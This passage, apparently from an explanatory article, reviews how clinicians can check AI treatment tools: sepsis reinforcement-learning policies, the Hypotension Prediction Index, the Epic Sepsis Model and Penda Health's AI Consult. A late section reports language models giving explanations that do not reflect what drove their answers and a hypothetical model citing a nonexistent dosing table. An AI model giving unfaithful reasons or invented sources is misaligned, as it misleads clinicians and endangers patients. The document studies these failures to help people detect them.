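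Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, used OVISS to show clinicians how to read such studies. The records did not show whether patients got the right antibiotics in time or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Murray and colleagues report that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both vasopressin and survival by about 46% each. Prompt, attentive care could easily be such a factor. They also note that in randomized trials, the risk of death was only about 5% lower with vasopressin and similar drugs, a difference that could be due to chance. Many patients in those trials may have received the drugs at the wrong time, so OVISS could still be right.

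Another difficulty is that small rewards could outweigh a death. The model lost 20 points when a patient died, gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, and gained points for other improvements. Ignoring those other points and the discount on later rewards, a patient whose dose fell in 21 separate hours and who then died would score +1. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights for every part of the reward, but Murray and colleagues point out that this made death count for even less, and would have liked a version in which the small rewards could never outweigh a death.

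Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared their model with simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine passes 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues considered these rules too easy to beat, because current guidance mentions starting at 0.25 to 0.5. A rule with a threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer comparison. If that rule had done as well as the model, doctors could have used it instead and checked it in their heads.

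Other researchers still use the AI Clinician's format of four-hour steps and 25 actions. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, kept both but replaced the reward. They used a language model to score each hospital course from 1 to 5 based on the patient's discharge summary, then trained a reward model on those scores. In past records, the resulting policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and similar mortality. Unlike the old reward of +100 or −100, the new one can distinguish a good recovery from bare survival. However, because it is a learned model, people can't read and dispute it as easily as they could the old one.

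### Verifying a policy with COOL-MC

Off-policy evaluation gives uncertain estimates. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) tried to get exact answers instead, using a model-checking tool called COOL-MC. Model checking calculates the probability of an event by working through all the transitions in a model. Gross used the tool on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers had built by applying the AI Clinician's method to data from about 17,000 of the Boston patients. The benchmark has 716 patient states and the same 25 actions.

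The tool first calculated that survival in this model ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best, and that no policy can bring the chance of entering a state with low blood pressure below 52.7%. Even the best policy therefore has a death rate of 12.5% in a simulation much like the AI Clinician's own, which makes the 1% to 2% implied by the 2018 estimate look even less plausible. The comparison is rough because that estimate came from different hospitals and counted only deaths in the hospital.

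Gross then trained a neural network that reached the maximum survival score of 87.5% and examined how it chose doses. In 93.4% of states, the input that mattered most was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in a hospital with different habits, despite its maximum score in the model. Examining the network this way has the advantage of revealing a pattern that a doctor looking at individual recommendations would be unlikely to notice. The pattern may also have a less worrying explanation. The network was given only 716 fixed sets of averages, and it may have used the previous dose to tell them apart.

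COOL-MC can also calculate specific safety measures, such as how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. A hospital could use these measures to reject a bad policy before it puts any patient at risk.

But the guarantees cover only the model. In the invented two-state example, a model checker would confirm that the vasopressor is worth exactly 53.4 in state 1. Its proof would rely on the 90% survival figure for state 2, which came from only ten patients. If the true figure is 80%, the proof is still valid but the advice is wrong. Model checking would not detect bias in the records either. It recomputes the results very thoroughly, but someone still has to review the data.

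During training, a "shield" replaced any action that was not among the best according to the model, so a "safe" action here means one with the highest calculated survival, not one that a doctor has judged safe. Gross repeats the benchmark developers' warning that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

### From records to trials

OVISS did not include a randomized trial, so it cannot show that following the model's advice saves lives. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The researchers planned to introduce the model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*.

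The VASSPR trial tests the medical idea without the software. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch, in random order, between two strategies. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and under the other, they wait until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

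The OVISS model would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, so much of its advice is to start the drug early, which VASSPR can test directly. If the lower threshold saves lives, doctors can follow it by reading a number off the pump. The trial will not show whether the model is right to withhold the drug from the other 13%, or whether its choice of hour for each patient is better than a fixed threshold.

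## The Hypotension Prediction Index and the Epic Sepsis Model: testing proprietary scores from outside

Hospitals also use commercial scores whose makers, unlike the AI Clinician's developers, do not publish the formulas. The Hypotension Prediction Index, from Edwards Lifesciences, warns anesthesiologists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates which patients are developing sepsis. Both scores prompt staff to assess and treat a patient quickly, though neither names a drug, and that urgency affects how US law classifies such software. Doctors cannot recompute either score, but outside researchers have tested both on thousands of patients.

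### From a pressure wave to a treatment

During major surgery, anesthesiologists often measure blood pressure continuously through a thin tube in an artery at the wrist. The monitor draws a wave for each heartbeat, and a finger cuff can record a similar wave without the tube. Pressure climbs steeply as the heart pushes blood out, peaks, and then falls, with a small notch when the heart's outlet valve closes. The steepness of the climb depends partly on how strongly the heart contracts, and the shape of the fall depends partly on how tight the blood vessels are. The wave may therefore change shape while the body is still compensating for a problem such as blood loss, before the pressure drops.

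The index converts the wave into a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a higher likelihood of hypotension (low blood pressure), defined here as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg for at least a minute. Enevoldsen and Vistisen explain in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (2022) that the index is a logistic regression, the same type of formula as PREVENT. Its developers examined 3,022 features of the wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them, then kept 23. According to *Hypotension Prediction Index and Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension*, a single-hospital study, the index also uses the patient's age, height and weight. Edwards has not published the 23 features or their coefficients, so doctors cannot calculate a score themselves, even though they know the type of equation.

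An alarm sounds when the index reaches 85. If it stays there for 40 seconds, a pop-up suggests treatment. Written rules then determine what the treatment is. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anesthesiology, describes the rules from a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery, where treatment started at an index of 70:

1. If the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat varied by 12% or more, the patient got fluid. Doctors gave more only if the first dose raised that amount by at least 10%.
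2. If fluid was not the answer and the heart was pumping too little, the patient got dobutamine, which strengthens its contractions.
3. If the heart was pumping enough but the mean pressure was 65 or lower, the patient got a vasopressor.

A doctor can follow and dispute each of these rules, but not the score that sets them off.

### How the choice of data may have inflated the accuracy

The developers' 2018 paper reported a C-statistic of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead. Enevoldsen and Vistisen, of Aarhus University, thought this was implausibly high and found a likely reason in the paper's methods section.

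The developers trained and tested the index on readings that came before hypotension and readings that did not. They took the first kind from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each episode, whatever the pressure was at the time. They took the second kind from the middle of a half-hour in which the mean pressure stayed above 75. Every reading below 75 in these data therefore came shortly before hypotension.

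Suppose, for example, that a hospital records 1,000 moments during surgery and tests a simple alarm that sounds whenever the mean pressure is below 75.

| Mean pressure now | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75 (alarm) | 70 | 270 |
| 75 or above (no alarm) | 30 | 630 |

The alarm sounds 340 times and is correct 70 times (21%). The developers' selection rule would remove the 270 false alarms from the data, because each occurred at a pressure below 75 and was not followed by hypotension. The same alarm on the same patients would then be correct 70 times out of 70 and would still catch 70% of the episodes.

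The developers' graph has this pattern. At one threshold, the index detected more than 60% of episodes with almost no false alarms, which Enevoldsen and Vistisen considered highly improbable for real patients.

The selection may also have harmed the index itself. A model trained on such data can predict perfectly from the mean pressure alone when it is below 75, and using any other feature of the wave can only make those predictions worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspected that the index was little more than the mean pressure on a different scale. They had found the selection problem by reviewing the basis for the index, without its formula, but they needed the formula to confirm this suspicion.

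They also looked at eight later validation studies, most of which used the same selection or did not explain theirs clearly. One that avoided the problem found a C-statistic of only 0.77, though it covered just 77 episodes. An accompanying editorial by Wijeysundera and colleagues (2022) called for rigorous new tests without the bias. The two critics, Vistisen and Enevoldsen, later published a position paper titled *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (2024).

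### The reply from the index's makers

In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), a group that included Edwards employees, reanalyzed data from 2,022 patients in earlier studies. They tested the index first with the original selection method, then at every usable moment. Among patients with an arterial catheter, the C-statistic for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead fell from 0.957 with the first method to 0.923 with the second.

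The index still predicted well without the selection, which is a good answer to the first criticism. But the same analysis supported the second, because mean pressure alone had a C-statistic of 0.932, slightly higher than the index's, and was also slightly better at 10 and 15 minutes.

Davies and colleagues argued that this comparison is misleading because any measurement that changes slowly predicts its own future. In their data, the current heart rate predicted whether the heart rate would be below 60 ten minutes later with a C-statistic of 0.973. This is true, but it does not support the index, because a commercial score should do better than the number already on the monitor. An anesthesiologist who wants a warning has no reason to care that the prediction is trivial.

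They also denied that the index only tracks the mean pressure. At a mean pressure of 75, the index ranged from 7 to 98. The other features therefore affect the score, but this range doesn't show that they improve it.

Their most practical objection was that treating everyone at a fixed pressure would lead to overtreatment, since hypotension followed within 15 minutes of only 18% of readings at exactly 72 mm Hg. But the index also produces many false alarms. In *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) found that hypotension followed 31.9% of the index's alarms and 32.9% of alarms from a mean pressure threshold of 72 mm Hg. They concluded that hospitals could replace the index with such a threshold. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review,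 cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the mean pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99, which means that sorting moments during surgery by either measure would give almost the same order.

### What waiting 40 seconds does

In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) studied 91 patients at a hospital in Amsterdam who had a total of 448 episodes of hypotension. They found one advantage of the index and traced it to something simpler.

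| Alarm | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85, immediate | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 56% | 1.1% |
| Mean pressure below 72, immediate | 27% | 0.8% |
| Mean pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50% | 0.5% |

The pop-up produced far fewer false alarms than an ordinary pressure alarm, but most of the difference disappeared when Rellum and colleagues gave the pressure alarm the same 40-second delay. The delay filters out brief dips in pressure without machine learning.

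The alarms gave an average warning of only two to three minutes, much less than the 5 to 15 minutes that the original tests suggested. Rellum and colleagues also point out that current monitors do not offer a 40-second pressure alarm, and that nobody has tested one as a trigger for treatment. Hospitals can buy the index today, by contrast, and researchers have tried it in randomized trials.

### Less hypotension, but no clear benefit to patients

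*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients managed with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes with low blood pressure. Their rates of kidney injury, complications and death were not significantly lower, and they did not go home sooner. The anesthesiologists knew which patients were in which group, so they may have watched blood pressure more closely when using the index.

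The trials disagreed even about whether using the index reduced hypotension. One trial of 214 patients found no reduction. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the trial's researchers suggested that anesthesiologists had not followed the alerts, perhaps because the warnings were too short or the treatment steps too complicated. Tsoumpa and colleagues' *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021) found less hypotension among 99 patients, but also more high blood pressure, a sign that some patients got too much treatment.

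By far the largest trial is Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues' *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (2025), with 917 patients at 28 hospitals in Spain and Jordan. Edwards had no part in it. When the index rose above 80, anesthesiologists gave fluid or drugs according to further measurements. They used blood pressure drugs in 89% of patients in the index group, compared with 77% under usual care, so the index changed treatment. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the usual-care group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Complications were slightly more common in the index group, at 31.9% versus 29.7%.

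The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of kidney injury, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They also did not collect blood pressure readings from the operations, so it is unclear whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without benefiting the patients' kidneys.

Smaller trials since then have mostly found similar results. The lung surgery trial found less hypotension with the index, but kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with it and 3 of 71 without it. A German pilot trial in head and neck surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, also reported less hypotension. It had a useful third group that received structured treatment without the index, but it planned only 25 patients per group.

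*The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a 2026 trial in cesarean sections, is more encouraging. Women in the index group had less hypotension and less nausea and vomiting. But the control group apparently had ordinary cuff readings, so continuous monitoring might explain some of the improvement.

No large trial has compared the index with a mean pressure alarm using the same treatment steps for both. Without such a trial, nobody can say whether the benefit comes from the 23 secret features or from reminding anesthesiologists to act sooner.

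### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 based on the health record. The first version is a penalized logistic regression, which is a weighted sum like PREVENT, but the fitting procedure keeps the coefficients small to avoid fitting chance patterns.

The best-known test of the Epic Sepsis Model came from the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. The C-statistic was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients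 had sepsis.

A doctor on the ward would have had trouble noticing how badly the model performed. In 100 typical stays, it would flag 18 patients, about two of whom had sepsis. The doctor would see about 16 false alarms, which is annoying but normal for hospital alarms. Another four or five patients would have sepsis but no alert, and the doctor would have no reason to connect them with the software. The researchers could count these patients without knowing the formula because they had everyone's scores and outcomes.

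Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to the 2026 paper *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible cause was that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterward may look accurate in a study without giving the doctor any new information.

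### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, made up of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs as age, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, nurses' assessments, medications, procedures and previous use of care. Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the model, but a doctor could not trace a score through all the trees by hand. Each hospital system can train the model on its own past patients.

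*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

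The second row uses thresholds at which each version caught 60% of the sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site. It also did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so its scores did not merely reflect the doctors' suspicions.

Most of its alerts are still false alarms. The table understates how often the person responding will meet one, because it counts a patient as correctly flagged if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. A nurse who responds to a high score wants to know about the next few hours. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis during their stay, but only 2% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Across the four systems, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

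The same score also means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set the threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

Another weakness involves patients whom the study left out. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis during that period, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of all sepsis patients there. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that they needed no alert, but the study did not test that.

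Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing anyone the scores. They compared three official definitions of sepsis, which identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same visits. The C-statistic was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A doctor checking whether an alert was right must therefore first decide what counts as sepsis. With the definition Epic used for training, the C-statistic fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

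Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations were using the second version, which had better results, while more than 100 were still using the first despite its poor published results.

### What outside tests miss

A validation study measures how often a score is right across many patients, so it can easily miss an error that affects one of them. An arterial line's sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If it hangs 10 cm too low, it reads about 7 mm Hg too high, and a true mean pressure of 64 appears as 71. The Hypotension Prediction Index then uses the wrong pressure, but a validation study would not reveal the error, because it relies on the same sensor to determine whether hypotension occurred. An anesthesiologist can find the error by checking the sensor's height.

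Testing can also miss faults in local data. Before Mass General Brigham could run Epic's model, its staff had to match the model's inputs to entries in their own records, which is the kind of step that went wrong in SystmOne. If a record had no entry for oxygen, the software treated the patient as breathing ordinary air. If a nurse started oxygen but forgot to record it, the patient would therefore look healthier than they were. A hospital that tests the model on its own data would probably notice if an input were missing for everyone, but if the fault affected only one ward, or only patients with one rare code, the overall C-statistic would barely change.

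Models can also become less accurate after the test, which researchers call drift. Laboratories change their equipment, and doctors change their habits, sometimes because of the model. Both studies' main definition of sepsis requires that doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to do both, a patient without sepsis may be counted as a case, and the false alarm as a correct one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from doctors, and they found no drift over five and a half months. But a silent test cannot show what will happen once doctors see the alerts, so a hospital has to keep testing.

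Neither study measured whether the second version saves lives. As with the Hypotension Prediction Index, that would take a trial.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

If outside tests can establish that a score is accurate, doctors may not need to understand how it works. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends roughly this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that medicine has long used treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Trials have also shown that some treatments with convincing explanations were useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this unreliable, verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining its results. He adds the condition that hospitals should use a system only for the specific task on which researchers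 have validated it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An interpretable model is one that people can follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules. Contrary to common belief, she finds that such models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data are well organized, as with diagnoses and test results. She also distrusts software that explains a black box afterward. An explanation that doesn't always match the black box is sometimes wrong, and if it did always match, it could be used in place of the black box.

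Rudin also argues that when a rule uses only three inputs, the person being scored can see if one is wrong. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, can take more than 100 inputs, and a typing error in one of them can affect a person's freedom without anyone noticing.

The Hypotension Prediction Index mostly supports Rudin's argument. A pressure alarm with a 40-second delay does almost as well, and any anesthesiologist can check it at a glance. The case is also a problem for London, whose argument depends on sound proof of accuracy. The index appeared to have that proof in 2018, and the main objection to it was published four years later. But London could fairly answer that better testing exposed the problem, and that doctors learned more from the trials than they would have from the formula.

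Epic's model is better evidence for London. The first version was a weighted sum, which was simpler and easier to read than the trees that replaced it, but it performed worse at all four sites. Epic changed several things at once, including the training on local patients, so this result does not refute Rudin. A fair test would give a simple model the same data and local training. If it matched the trees, hospitals would have little reason to accept a score their doctors cannot follow.

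Even with a public formula, doctors would have to check the inputs. QRISK2's formula was public, but SystmOne still gave patients wrong scores for about seven years.

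## AI Consult at Penda Health: treatment advice from a language model

AI Consult runs inside the record system of Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network. It uses a language model to write treatment advice in full sentences and give a reason for it, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model gives a nurse a number without a reason.

Penda has 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and treats nearly every kind of condition, from ear infections to high blood pressure. Penda had already introduced written rules for treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines then rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality-improvement work. But the rules covered only some common conditions.

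### From a typed note to an alert

AI Consult runs each time a clinician fills in a key field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on. The record system sends the language model the note so far, including the patient's age, weight and vital signs. It also sends a prompt, a long written instruction that describes the clinics, summarizes treatment guidelines and gives examples of notes that deserve each level of alert. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a checkmark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

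One published example is a 17-month-old with diarrhea who weighed 11.5 kg and had a heart rate of 159. The clinician planned to give rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug for certain bacteria and parasites. A stool test had found no parasites. AI Consult raised a red alert because nothing in the note justified metronidazole, and the clinician removed it from the plan.

The alert did not mention the child's weight or heart rate, so nobody can tell from it whether either number affected its advice. It also gave no volume for the rehydration fluid. The clinician's final note specified 115 mL after each loose stool, or 10 mL per kilogram for a child weighing 11.5 kg.

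### Why wording can change the advice

PREVENT has a coefficient for blood pressure, and anyone can look it up. A language model has no coefficient for blood pressure or weight. It splits the prompt and the note into short pieces of text called tokens, then uses billions of fitted numbers to give every possible next token a score. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of picking a token is

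e^(score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens),

where T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the model is choosing between "stop", with a score of 2, and "continue", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "continue" 27% of the time. At 0.1, the setting in Penda's later trial, it writes "continue" about once in 22,000 attempts. A low temperature therefore removes most of the randomness, unless two scores are nearly equal.

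The wording of the note can still change the recommendation. If another clinician describes the same child differently and the two scores swap, the model will recommend "continue" just as reliably. PREVENT gives the same answer for the same numbers, however a doctor phrases the note.

One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult sometimes "keeps on changing the approach of management." Some changes are reasonable because each run uses more of the note, but the clinician cannot tell whether new facts or new phrasing caused them. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) also describe inconsistent advice from language models on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment.

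### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, AI Consult ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones it would have raised. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access to AI Consult.

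Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the reported figures, treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with AI Consult and about 57% without it. Those rates are high partly because the definition of a treatment error was broad and included, for example, a medicine that might cause unnecessary minor harm.

The raters judged care only from the visit notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, and a fuller note may get a better rating for the same care. Longer notes probably explain some of the improvement, but the raters also found fewer inappropriate medicines, which is harder to attribute to note-taking. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

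In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the calls. The median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 minutes without it.

The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was a green checkmark, compared with 68% where it was red. Errors were therefore less likely after a green response, but green did not rule them out. Penda's safety reports include a case in which a patient in the first trimester of pregnancy received a drug she should not have had, and AI Consult suggested no safer alternative. Penda found no report in which the advice itself caused harm.

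### The later trial and its patients

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the design or analysis.

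Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or receiving an inappropriate prescription. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, though chance could also explain this difference. The direction probably reversed because the clinics supplied different shares of each group's patients. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. If its patients did worse for other reasons, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse.

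The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one that would matter across hundreds of thousands of visits.

Reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the AI. But there was no clear change in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or started treatment for it, steps that a single written rule could have prompted.

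Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. In 72% of cases, the physicians thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Officers were using their own judgment, but on this evidence it was often worse than the software's. The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often AI Consult missed a problem.

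Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Better models might produce better alerts, but that alone would not make officers act on them.

### What the explanation lets a clinician check

No clinician can recompute an AI Consult alert, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's fitted numbers.

Unusually, Agweyu and colleagues published the full prompt, so a doctor can read the instructions and object to them. Edwards allows less scrutiny of its Hypotension Prediction Index. But AI Consult's prompt does not determine the answer the way ATHENA's rules did. The answer also depends on the model's training, which nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

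The explanation mainly helps clinicians judge the recommendation, because it points to something they can check. In the diarrhea case, the clinician could check the stool result and recall what metronidazole is for. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert about a four-month-old's raised heart rate. The clinical officer listened to the child's chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer could act on the alert without knowing how the model had produced it, because the murmur was separate evidence.

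A doctor can also question a language model, but not a fixed score. AI Consult's pop-ups appear to be one-way, though a clinician can edit the note and see whether the color changes. Chat products do take questions, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers verified US professionals a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians. A doctor can ask which guideline supports a dose, then open the guideline and read the relevant line. This is much more useful than asking "are you sure?", which only produces more generated text.

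### When the stated reason did not produce the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with misleading cues that never appeared in the models' explanations. A model can therefore give a correct answer with a complete and sensible explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the answer.

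Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affected its advice by changing the input. Reading the explanation more carefully will not show this. Suppose a model advises against diltiazem "because the heart rate is 54." A researcher deletes the heart rate from the note and runs the model again. If the advice stays the same, the heart rate was not necessary for it. But the model may have had a second good reason for the same advice, so researchers repeat the test over many cases.

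*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 questions from a medical licensing exam dataset, found that accuracy and consistency across repeated attempts are both poor guides to whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The study treats robustness to harmless rephrasing as a separate requirement, because a model can faithfully explain an answer that would have been reversed if the question had been worded differently.

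The metronidazole alert included a good reason to stop the drug, so a doctor could judge that advice without knowing whether the reason produced the alert. But a doctor who wants to know whether the software will handle the next child correctly needs to know what actually produced it. If the model had learned only that alerts often follow the word "metronidazole," it would raise the same alert for a child who needed the drug.

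A convincing explanation can also make a bad dose harder to catch. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability, imagines a 7 kg infant with a urinary infection and early kidney trouble. The model has the right age and weight but recommends a fixed dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, as if for an adult, and cites a children's dosing table that does not exist. Looking for the table would have exposed the error, but a hurried clinician approves the dose without checking, and the drug damages the child's hearing and kidneys. The danger is realistic enough that researchers have run trials on whether doctors catch language models' errors.

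### Calculations and doses by weight

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review AI errors case by case, as surgeons review deaths. One of its five cases uses a real output from Claude Opus 4.7, which recommended "standard dosing" of amoxicillin for a 17 kg child with an ear infection but did not calculate the dose. That calculation matters because the dose depends on weight. At 80 mg per kilogram a day, for example, this child would need 1,360 mg a day and a 10 kg child would need 800 mg. The cases illustrate the review method and do not measure how often such errors occur.

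Benchmarks give rates, but they depend heavily on the task and on what help the model has.

| Model | Task and help | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Vague request; had to choose the calculators and find the data | 34% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | Named calculator; one worked example | 63% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V | Named calculator; formula supplied | 82% | *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* |
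| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Named calculator; could write and run code | 86% | Cited by Zhong and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Named calculator; GPT-5.5 had written the calculator program | 87% | Zhong and colleagues |

The first row comes from *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models in 118 clinical scenarios. The models had to search a patient database and work out which calculations a doctor would want. They could run code, but often did the arithmetic in text. The other rows use versions of an easier test, MedCalc-Bench, in which the question names the calculation and the note contains the data. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the scores are more useful for showing where errors arise than for judging what the best models can do now.

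Much of the difficulty was remembering formulas. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found that giving a model the formula worked better than elaborate training. It also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, which supply the reference answers. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists other typical mistakes, such as skipping a unit conversion or continuing when a required input, such as weight, is missing.

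A doctor can ask the model to show the working for a dose. If it writes "80 mg × 17 kg = 1,360 mg a day," the doctor can check the 80 in a reference book, the 17 in the chart and the multiplication by hand. The working establishes the dose even if the model arrived at it another way. This is one of the few cases in which a language model's output is easier to check than a proprietary score.

### Passing the arithmetic to a calculator

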